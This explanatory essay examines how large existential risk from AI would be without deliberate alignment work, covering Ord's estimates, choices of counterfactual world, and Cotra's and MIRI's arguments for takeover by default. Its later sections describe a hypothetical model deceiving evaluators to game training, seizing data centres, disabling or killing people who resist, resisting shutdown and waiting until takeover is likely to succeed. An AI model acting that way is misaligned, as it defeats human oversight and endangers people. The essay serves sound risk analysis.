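# How large would existential risk from AI be without deliberate alignment work? Estimating the baseline and using it

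## What the question asks and where it came from

The baseline risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody deliberately tried to align it. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Aligning a system means making it pursue the aims its developers intend. The scenario is hypothetical, since AI companies already pay people to work on alignment. Donors, governments and AI companies still need an estimate of the baseline risk, because they cannot tell what alignment work achieves without some idea of what would happen without it.

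Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, according to *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. The essay attributes this range partly to uncertainty about how much safety research will have grown by the time such AI arrives and how seriously people will take the danger. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give very different estimates because one expects a decade of careful work and the other expects none.

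### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted such catastrophes into four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
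- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an example without extinction, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an observer just after such a takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to count events that would very probably last, even without proof that they will. An estimate that covers only extinction will also be lower than one that covers all four classes, even if the same person makes both.

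An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A system can have an aim in this sense without desiring anything. A chess program aims at checkmate in that it calculates where each move could lead and picks moves that fit a plan ending there. The Cold Takes essay gives the example of an assistant with a web browser, which a customer has told to buy a great television at a great price. If training has instead left the assistant aiming at a high satisfaction score, lying to a seller or hiding a defect from the customer may help it get one.

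An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. For example, AI systems that run most factories, banks and weapons might stop following instructions at a time when no government can switch them off. Official documents tend to use the broader phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses it for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

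Misalignment, AI takeover and existential catastrophe don't always occur together. The assistant that lies about a television is misaligned but poses no existential threat. Greaves allows that even a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, since the AI systems in charge might go on to fill the long future with beings whose lives go well. And a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to seize the world permanently, an existential catastrophe without misalignment that alignment work would do little to prevent. An estimate of existential risk from AI in general therefore includes some danger that alignment work cannot remove and that an estimate of takeover risk leaves out.

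Deliberate alignment work aims to prevent catastrophic misalignment and goes beyond what a company needs to make a product usable and saleable. One example is Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks). Rohin Shah, who heads that work, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the company "didn't need to have it" and spends the money anyway. A filter that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting customers is ordinary safety work, because a company would want one even if it never considered AI takeover.

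### How developers make a language model

Most of the debate concerns language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Developers train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights") whenever it makes a mistake, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely text from the internet, and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a wide range of facts and styles but tends to continue a text instead of doing what a user wants.

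Developers then turn the base model into a product through post-training. They may begin with supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples they selected. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the score, for instance by testing whether code runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. The second method suits the long technical tasks that companies most want AI agents to do. Earlier capability gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but in recent years gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

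Throughout training, the score depends on what the model does. A developer who rewards a model for code that passes tests selects for whatever inner process produces that code. Several processes could do so, including an aim to write good code and an aim to pass tests by any available means. Developers never set the aim directly.

Anthropic says that its post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed both to make the model an effective assistant and to make its behaviour match the values in Claude's "constitution", a document that sets out how the company's models should act. Because one stage of training serves both goals, anyone imagining Claude without the alignment effort has to decide how much of that stage to remove. Even without that effort, any company that wanted to sell an assistant would still do some values training.

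### Why anyone wants a baseline

Call the baseline risk B, and call W the risk in the same world once people add the alignment work. The total value of the work, in percentage points of risk, is

B − W.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without alignment work (B) and 12% with it (W), so the work is worth 8 percentage points. It would also be worth 8 points if the two figures were 90% and 82%. Someone who agrees on the 12% but puts the baseline at 13% must value the same work at one point. So we can't tell from a single headline figure whether alignment work is worth much. Many headline figures are also closer to W than to B, because people's best guess of the actual risk (their expected risk) already counts the efforts they expect others to make.

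Real pairs of figures are harder to interpret. In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, could bring that down to 5%, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. The effort would be worth 5 percentage points of expected value, which differ from points of probability when a bad outcome destroys only part of the future's value. The 10% is also not an estimate of the risk without any alignment effort, because Christiano assumed that developers would try to build AI that does what people want.

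In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares another pair of starting risks, using a mathematical model of a single AI company. The company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety, with more of the shift early on. The extra safety research lowers a starting risk of 75% to 51%, a drop of 24 percentage points, and a starting risk of 25% to 14%, a drop of 11 points. Gan presents these figures as a scenario based on judgments of risk, not as estimates of the real probabilities. Both starting risks already include the effect of the 5% devoted to safety, so they are not baselines in the sense defined above, and the zero-effort risk in this model would be higher.

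Gan's two results show how the value of the same work depends on the starting risk. In the model, danger accumulates month by month, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the accumulated danger. The percentages imply that the extra research cuts H by a little under half in both cases. That cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than twice as many percentage points when the starting risk is 75% as when it is 25%. A funder who knew exactly what proportion of H a research programme would remove would still need a figure for the starting risk to state the programme's value.

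No experiment can measure B and W, because history runs only once, with one level of effort. If advanced AI arrives and all goes well, that outcome alone will not show whether alignment work prevented a disaster or there was never much danger. B and W therefore have to be degrees of belief that the evidence supports. Bostrom defends this usage with the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe in this sense for as long as a person cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

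The Cold Takes essay gives a second reason for imagining a world without special effort. It assumes that companies race ahead with "no countermeasures" in order to clarify what a countermeasure would have to accomplish. The essay compares this to finding out where a ship is pointing now before asking where its voyage will end. Used this way, the baseline helps people choose what to work on, even if they never put a percentage on it.

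### How the question arose

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he argued that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if a machine rapidly improves itself to far beyond human ability. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed several researchers who doubted this and expected AI researchers to solve safety problems in the ordinary course of their work. One was Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). The Cold Takes essay later restated the case for disaster by default in terms of modern training methods. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that AI safety had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research, though its search missed some organisations.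 Shah now leads alignment work at one of the largest AI companies and still sees no compelling argument that catastrophe happens by default, though he finds it plausible enough to justify a great deal of effort. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

This growth has changed what "by default" means. When few people worked on alignment, someone could picture a world without such work by extrapolating from the world as it was. In 2026, they must first imagine removing the existing teams, training methods and tests, then decide what companies would have put in their place. The evidence has also improved, because researchers can now study capable models directly, but the leading models are products of the alignment work that the baseline excludes.

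### The steps of an estimate

A person who wants to estimate the baseline, and then use it, can take the work in this order:

1. Specify the world without the effort: which teams, methods and rules disappear, and which remain because a company would want them anyway.
2. Weigh the arguments about what ordinary training produces in very capable systems, including the argument that it leads to takeover.
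3. Check those arguments against experiments on models that researchers trained without alignment measures.
4. Judge how much safety companies and governments would supply for their own reasons, such as paying customers, existing law or alarm at a visible failure.
5. Compare published estimates, after working out which event, which period and which world each one describes.
6. Combine the parts into a number, with a range that reflects how uncertain each part is.
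7. Move from the baseline to the risk that remains after everyone else's expected efforts, work out how far one more unit of money or labour would lower it, and compare that with what the same money could do elsewhere.

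## Choosing the world without extra alignment work

"Without alignment work" can describe several worlds. In one, companies never train their models in how to behave. In another, they do only what their customers demand. In a third, the industry keeps its present safety teams but never adds to them. The danger differs between these worlds, so the first step in an estimate is to specify which one it describes. The table compares five candidates.

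| World | What stops | What continues | What a comparison with the actual world measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training of any kind | All training in how to behave, including the training that makes a product helpful and polite | Pretraining, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding | The value of all behavioural training, much of which companies would do anyway |
| Only ordinary safety work | Research, training, tests and rules that aim to prevent takeover | Safety work that companies do for customers, reputation and existing law | The total value of deliberate alignment work |
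| Effort frozen at today's level | Growth in staff, money and political attention | Existing teams and rules | The value of the growth that people expect |
| No further work by people motivated by existential risk | That group's work, from a stated date | Everyone else's work, including their response to visible failures | What that group adds |
| The actual world plus a huge research effort | Nothing | Everything people already expect to do, with far more research on top | How much risk further work could still remove |

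The baseline risk B is the risk in a world with only ordinary safety work, which resembles what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "naive safety effort". Researchers can more closely approximate a world with no alignment training at all, because they can train a model without it. That world has less safety work than the baseline, so a risk estimate for it will usually be higher than B.

Even the world with only ordinary safety work is hard to define precisely, partly because of existing law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among several recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control. A strict baseline would exclude rules that legislators wrote with such catastrophes in mind and keep ordinary consumer protection.

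Visible failures make the baseline harder to define. If an AI agent in this world stole from thousands of bank customers, the company would fix the fault for commercial reasons. But if the theft also led a government to fund research on preventing takeover, that research would be deliberate alignment work, which the baseline excludes. A strict baseline therefore describes a strange world where nobody responds to a near-disaster with deliberate alignment work. A looser version removes only the work people do before such a warning sign. Anyone who expects plenty of warning will estimate a much lower risk under the looser version, so people who give estimates should say which version they used.

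The world without people motivated by existential risk avoids this problem, since governments and companies there can respond as they like. Rohin Shah was optimistic about a world of this kind in his 2019 AI Impacts interview. But removing these people doesn't necessarily remove their jobs. If everyone at Google DeepMind who worries about AI takeover resigned, the company might fill some of the posts with researchers who had never thought about it.

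Freezing safety effort at today's level requires choosing a date and a unit of measurement. If the number of safety workers stayed at 1,100 while the industry grew, their share of it would shrink, and keeping that share constant would require steady hiring. The date matters because political concern can fall, so a world with concern frozen at its 2023 level would differ from one with concern frozen at its 2026 level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worries about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024 and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions instead.

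### Toby Ord's figures

*The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how much the choice of world can matter. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. Ord explained the AI figure to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, as the product of two judgments. There is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future:

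0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Both headline figures are expected risks that already account for how Ord expects humanity to respond. Ord thinks that as these technologies mature, people will see signs of their power that they can't ignore, perhaps including near misses, and will act. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the risks, Ord's guess for the total would be about one in three. Ord compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets, and thinks humanity will probably remove one before pulling the trigger and could remove both with a serious effort.

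Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether "business as usual" meant continuing with roughly the present effort rather than doing nothing. Ord confirmed that it did, and added that the idea is hard to define. The one in three estimate therefore assumes that effort stays at its level around 2020. With no effort at all, the risk would presumably be higher. The field has grown a great deal since 2020, so anyone who quotes the estimate today is assuming less safety work than people have already done.

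Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Doubling the one in ten to one in five is tempting, but it assumes that the expected response halves the danger from AI just as it halves the total. Ord's totals allow a wider range. If the risks are independent, a total of one in six with one in ten from AI leaves about 7.4% for everything else. Now raise the total to one in three:

- if the expected response does nothing about AI, the business-as-usual risk from AI is still 10%;
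- if the expected response acts only on AI, the business-as-usual risk from AI is 1 − (2/3)/0.926, or about 28%.

Ord named AI and engineered pandemics as the two largest risks when he explained why people would respond, so something between these extremes best fits his account.

In *The Precipice*, Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure for AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, a range wider than the gap between business as usual and the expected response. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls even this range surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. The choice of world still matters, because a mistake about how dangerous AI is would make the estimates for both worlds too high or both too low. A reader who thinks Ord is three times too pessimistic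 can divide both estimates by three and still conclude that the response halves the risk.

### Removing the effort and learning that it is absent

There are two ways to think about a world without alignment work. One is to imagine removing the work and leaving everything else as it is, including how hard the problem is and how careful companies are. The other is to imagine learning that nobody is doing the work, and ask what else would then probably be true. Statisticians write the probability of catastrophe as P(catastrophe | do(no work)) in the first case and P(catastrophe | no work) in the second.

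They differ because people have reasons for neglecting a problem. The problem may have looked easy, in which case learning that it was neglected is reassuring. Or the people in charge may be careless, in which case they will be careless about security and testing too.

Removing alignment work from a hypothetical world can give a very different risk estimate from learning that people neglected it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alignment problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that without alignment work the risk is 5% if it's easy and 45% if it's hard. Removing the work doesn't change how likely the problem is to be easy, so the risk is the average, 25%. Now suppose people can partly see how hard the problem is, so they would neglect the work 60% of the time if it were easy and 10% of the time if it were hard. Learning that they neglected it then raises the chance that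 the problem is easy from 50% to 86%, which puts the risk at about 11%.

Carelessness has the opposite effect. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be careful or careless, and the risk without alignment work is 15% with careful ones and 35% with careless ones. The risk after removing the work is again 25%. If careless institutions neglect alignment 60% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time, learning that alignment was neglected raises the estimated risk to about 32%.

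Estimating the value of alignment work, B − W, requires the first kind of probability, because B − W measures how much the risk would change if the work were missing but the problem were just as hard as it really is. The second kind is useful to someone who hears that a particular new company has no alignment team and wants to know how worried to be about that company.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord drew a related distinction between risks that people have lowered and risks they have discovered were lower all along. He used climate change as an example of both. The worst of the standard emissions scenarios no longer looks likely, partly because people acted to cut emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated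 chance of extreme warming because scientists had measured the climate's sensitivity better, not because anyone had changed it.

The same distinction matters when someone's estimate of AI risk falls, say from 20% to 10%. If it fell because alignment researchers found methods that work, B may still be 20%, and the drop measures their success. But if the problem turned out to be easier than it looked, B has fallen too, and the drop isn't due to their work.

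Ord's talk described changes of both kinds in AI. New government institutes and international meetings are among the ways people have lowered risk. By contrast, companies would have shifted from game-playing systems to language models anyway, for commercial reasons. Language models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, and Ord thought the remaining challenge was to make them care about those values. Any safety this shift brings lowers both B and W. Racing between large companies, which Ord counted as bad news, probably raises both. Ord called the overall picture mixed and gave no new number for AI.

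### The outcome and the time horizon

An estimator also has to decide which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's one in ten estimate covers any loss of humanity's long-term potential. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI was an extinction risk, since even an AI that went badly wrong might find humans interesting enough to keep. Ord would still count it as an existential catastrophe if people existed only to serve the AI's purposes, because humanity's future would be drastically poorer.

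Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to when people die. For an asteroid, that might be the last day anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it. The point of no return in an AI takeover might be the last day people could have shut the systems down, even if daily life went on normally for years afterward. An estimator who dates the catastrophe by its visible harm will place it later, perhaps outside the period the estimate covers.

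The length of the period an estimate covers can change it as much as a real disagreement can. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Ord's estimate, which covers a hundred years, with one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that runs only to 2070. Someone who thinks the risk is a steady 0.2% a year would estimate a total of about 8% (1 − 0.998⁴⁴) for the 44 years from 2026 to 2070, and about 18% for a hundred years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people often mistakenly use cumulative risk, which builds up over a long time, when they should use the risk in a single period.

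A steady yearly rate may suit AI badly, though, because much of the danger could fall in the few years after advanced AI arrives. If so, a clearer approach is to estimate the chance that such AI arrives separately from the chance of catastrophe if it does. Ord's 20% is an estimate of the second chance. Someone who accepts it but is now nearly certain that smarter-than-human AI will arrive this century should put the risk close to 20% instead of 10%, even if their views on alignment haven't changed.

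### Risks that alignment work may leave in place

AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in at least four ways: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, seizure of power by people using AI, and gradual disempowerment. Alignment work is meant to prevent the first, and its effect on the other three is much less certain.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Alignment research can help a little, because a developer who knows how to instil values reliably can also make a model's refusals harder to break, but it doesn't stop a criminal from training or modifying a model to obey.

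Seizure of power differs from most misuse because the people responsible may already run companies or governments. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists concentration of power among a few humans separately from misalignment, and suggests that extreme wealth inequality could cause it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Better alignment could help the people who seize power, because their AI systems would obey them more reliably.

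Gradual disempowerment does not require a malicious actor or an AI rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they tend to break down if they neglect basic human needs. AI that replaces people in most jobs would weaken both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' dependence on people.

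In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. People earn money by producing things and then spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply it. If AI does the work, most of the income no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them. Governments could also have less reason to serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to a "rentier state" that lives on oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. An automated army would have no soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

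Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this even if they notice it, because firms and countries that hold back would lose ground to those that don't, and some remedies move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a state paid an income to everyone who lost a job to AI, those people would come to rely on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and government. In the extreme version, they can't afford food or land. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, and they stress that it could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions.

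*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. It is therefore hard to tell when the point of no return has passed, and so whether the catastrophe falls within a given period. The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of these accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of gradual disempowerment accounts.

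Alignment work could make gradual disempowerment more or less likely. Honest AI advisers might warn people early that they were losing influence, but firms and governments would also hand decisions over sooner to AI they could trust. There is no good evidence about which effect is larger, so it's reasonable to leave gradual disempowerment out of the risk that alignment work removes, and to state that it has been left out.

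The choice of scope limits how much alignment work can be worth. Suppose the total risk from AI is 20% with only ordinary safety work, with 12% from takeover by misaligned AI and 8% from the other three routes. If alignment work didn't affect those three, even solving alignment perfectly would lower the total by only 12 percentage points.

Ord's one in ten is hard to place on this scale. His discussion of AI concentrates on a system that seizes control, but the book also mentions a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the figure might cover all of these or only some. If it covers only an AI seizing control, Ord's total for AI should be higher than one in ten. If it covers all three, the part that alignment work can reduce is smaller than one in ten.

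### Mistakes to look for

One common mistake is to change the counterfactual world partway through an argument. Suppose the risk is 60% with no alignment training, 20% with only ordinary safety work, and 12% in the actual world. An advocate who subtracts 12% from 60% credits alignment researchers with reducing the risk by 48 percentage points, but companies would have achieved 40 of those for their own reasons. A sceptic can make the reverse mistake by assuming that companies would have had the methods alignment researchers invented even without those researchers.

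Another mistake is to quote an expected risk as a baseline. Ord's estimate of one in ten already allows for the work people will do to reduce the risk. A reader who takes it as the risk if nobody acts, and then halves it to allow for that work, gets one in twenty and has counted the work twice.

People also confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. The introduction to Ord's interview with Wiblin and colleagues describes the one in six as humanity's chance "of being extinguished this century", and Wiblin later describes the book's table as estimates of human extinction. Ord replied that the one in six was the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, which includes a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors. A reader who relied on the introduction might see a large disagreement between Ord's figure and someone else's 5% chance of extinction,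 even though the two people could hold the same view.

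## The argument that ordinary training leads to AI takeover, and the replies

The most explicit argument for a high baseline dates from 2022, when Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described how a company could train a very capable model by familiar methods, correct every fault it found, and still lose control of it. Transformative AI is Cotra's term for AI that could bring an explosion of progress in science and technology. She concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

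- Racing forward: companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far: reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, with people supplying many of the scores, is enough to produce models that can do scientific research on their own, and then still more powerful ones.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover.

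Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions to simplify the analysis, not as forecasts. She finds the second plausible but doesn't defend it. Her conclusion is therefore a conditional probability, and a baseline estimate based on it has to allow for the chance that the assumptions fail. In a world with only ordinary safety work, the third holds by definition. The first probably holds too, because companies that never think about takeover won't pause for fear of it, though cost or regulation could still slow them down. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the second assumption holds.

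By 2026 companies were training models in much the way Cotra described, though they relied heavily on automatic checks. Cotra considers fully automatic scoring even riskier than human scoring, so this difference doesn't weaken her argument.

### From competence to playing the training game

Cotra presents the argument as a story about a company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex in one long run, keeps it away from the internet at first, and then releases it into a world that AI hasn't yet changed much. Cotra thinks it very unlikely that events will happen exactly this way. She expects slower and messier progress, but thinks the conclusion would still apply.

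Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers. It then trains Alex with reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematical puzzles and programming to business advice. Because the tasks are so varied, memorised tricks stop working, and Alex develops a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long, inventive plans. This step mostly restates the assumption that the training method scales.

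Alex also comes to understand its own training, an ability Cotra calls situational awareness. It reads about machine learning, does research in the field, and spends much of its training interacting with the people who score it. Magma could try to hide the relevant facts, but a model that knew nothing about machine learning couldn't help improve it.

When Cotra wrote, OpenAI's GPT-3 could identify itself as a language model but couldn't consistently predict text about its own design and training. Later models did better. *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger from AI, describes an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which a model with secret instructions worked out, clumsily, when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it.

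Once a model understands how people score it, honest behaviour may no longer score best, because evaluators have false beliefs and blind spots and will sometimes prefer an answer that suits them to a true one. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex, her hypothetical model, in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by hiding this. Modern evaluators presumably also make errors they can't see. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever looks best to its evaluators, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", over one that is always honest.

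In Cotra's scenario, ordinary safety work by the AI company Magma changes how its model, Alex, can best game its training, but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex does best by exploiting the blind spots they still have, and if Magma sets traps, such as a fake chance to cheat, Alex does best by judging which chances are fake. Cotra expects that Alex will eventually pass every safety test Magma can devise, and that problems such as prejudiced speech or deleted files will largely disappear.

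Even with better evaluators and more traps, an always-honest model can at best tie with one that is dishonest only when it raises the score. Let p be the share of training tasks on which the model can detect that a dishonest answer would score higher, and let g be the average gain from giving that answer. A model that is honest except on those tasks outscores an always-honest model by an average of p × g per task. Better evaluators and more traps reduce p and g, but neither can fall below zero.

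Training may not find the dishonest strategy even if that strategy scores higher. A deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its false story, which takes extra computation, and if p × g is tiny, this could be enough to make training favor honesty. Cotra finds such arguments unconvincing because they assume that training powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist would still settle for a strategy that predictably scores lower.

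Some optimists accept this part of the argument. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah agreed that developers could quite easily accidentally train a model to be deceptive, and that this might even be likely. Experiments on reward hacking confirm that models already exploit flaws in their scoring. The direct harm from this is limited, though. Students, employees and advertisers also bend the truth when they are rewarded for it, and nobody considers that an existential threat.

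### From chasing rewards to seizing control

The danger in Cotra's story comes after Magma releases Alex. Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. These design better chips and AI software, which allow more and better copies. Soon the people at Magma can follow the work about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they score Alex on crude results such as profits.

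At that point, a model that has learned to get high scores by any available means has a better option than pleasing people. It could take over the data centre that stores the scores, or threaten the people who enter them. It would then have to stop anyone who tried to take back control, possibly by disabling or killing them. Cotra stresses that this would be training generalising well, because Alex would be applying what it learned to a new situation. She therefore doesn't expect larger models to solve the problem by generalising better.

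Alex might also have learned aims other than a high score. Cotra compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them desires for sex, companionship and money. She argues that most such aims would still be easier to achieve if people couldn't retrain Alex or switch it off. A wish to help people would be an exception, and Cotra allows that training could produce one. But a helpful model that was always honest would have lost points, so training would have pushed it, like any other model, to deceive people when that scored better. It would then look the same in training as models with quite different aims, so high scores would be no reason to expect a helpful model.

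Shah mainly objects to this step from chasing rewards to seizing control. He argues that companies won't run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a year, and will probably go no further than a week or a month. A model trained on such tasks should learn to get the highest score it can within that time. It might cheat or tamper with records, but a plan to take over the world would rarely raise its score so soon. World control is useful mainly for ambitious goals that lie much further in the future.

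Cotra's own description of the training strengthens this objection, since Magma trains Alex to maximise its score only up to the end of the current task. For Alex to seek a takeover that secures high scores indefinitely, its aim would have to extend beyond anything training rewarded. Shah knows of no argument that rules this out, but doesn't think people should expect it by default.

There are two reasons to think the aim might extend further into the future. The first is that companies want AI that can manage projects lasting months or years, and MIRI argues that success at such projects requires a disposition to keep pursuing an outcome whatever gets in the way. If so, a model trained on month-long tasks would have to become more persistent as well as more skilled. But a model could also plan a year ahead because its instructions called for it, without having any aim of its own that lasted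 that long. The commercial demand is therefore stronger evidence that models will plan far ahead than that they will have long-range aims.

The other reason is that developers may revise scores later. In Cotra's story, Magma looks back through Alex's past work and lowers the scores for any misbehaviour it finds. The final score for this week's task then depends partly on what happens next month, so a model that aims at that score has a reason to care who controls the records by then. How much this matters depends on how often companies revise scores and whether models come to aim at the revised ones. No one has shown that either happens on the scale the argument requires. Shah's objection is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that training on short tasks automatically leads to takeover, though it doesn't refute Cotra.

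### Why punishing a failed attempt may teach patience

Suppose Alex tries to seize control too early and Magma stops it. With only a naive safety effort, Magma would give the attempt a very low score, search for similar behaviour in the past, and train against that too. Alex could learn never to try to seize control, or to try only when it is sure to succeed. Both lessons are consistent with the scores, because nobody could penalise a takeover that worked.

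A simple calculation shows how a penalty could lead to patience. Say that a successful takeover is worth V to the model, a failed one costs it L, and carrying on as usual is worth nothing either way. An attempt with probability q of success is worthwhile if

qV > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (V + L).

If failure is as bad for the model as success is good, the model should act once its chance of success passes 50%. If Magma makes failure nine times as bad, the model should wait until the chance passes 90%. The heavier penalty prevents the attempts that people could most easily have stopped, which would also have served as early warnings. It has less effect on the attempts most likely to succeed.

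This calculation assumes that the model already treats takeover as a means to an end and weighs it like any other plan. Penalties might instead change the model's aims, or leave it averse to seizing power whatever the odds. Researchers can't safely test which would happen, because a fair test would require giving a model a real chance to take over. Magma could also shut Alex down, but Cotra notes that it would lose a lot by doing so if competitors were about to release similar models.

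### The claim that almost any goal would be fatal

Cotra says only that avoiding takeover probably takes specific measures, not that it is extremely hard. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, almost any goal it ends up with will lead to human extinction.

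MIRI argues that an AI with superhuman skill at long, difficult projects must be persistent in the way the chess program Stockfish is. Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but never stops playing to win. By this argument, such an AI would treat a person who tries to change its goal or turn it off as another obstacle.

They argue that training won't give the AI the goal its developers chose. The book's online supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks, or a mixture of these. Each preference would produce a red barn in training, but could lead to something different in a much smarter AI with more control over its surroundings.

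The supplement draws a parallel with human evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants without giving them a strong wish for as many as possible. Few people queue to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born who each carried one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 children. Almost half of the more than 1,500 respondents said no, though Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously.

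The last part of the argument is that most goals are incompatible with human survival. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and control. People use resources the AI could use for other purposes, and they might build a rival AI. Even an AI that saw no threat in people could make the Earth uninhabitable with the waste heat from rapid industrial growth.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. This figure is for a world where alignment research continues, so it isn't specifically an estimate of the baseline. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would succeed. On this view, the risk is very high with or without alignment work, and the work reduces it only slightly. Someone who cites MIRI's figure as evidence for a high baseline therefore can't assume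 that the same view makes alignment research valuable. MIRI recommends halting progress towards superhuman AI.

### The dispute over counting goals

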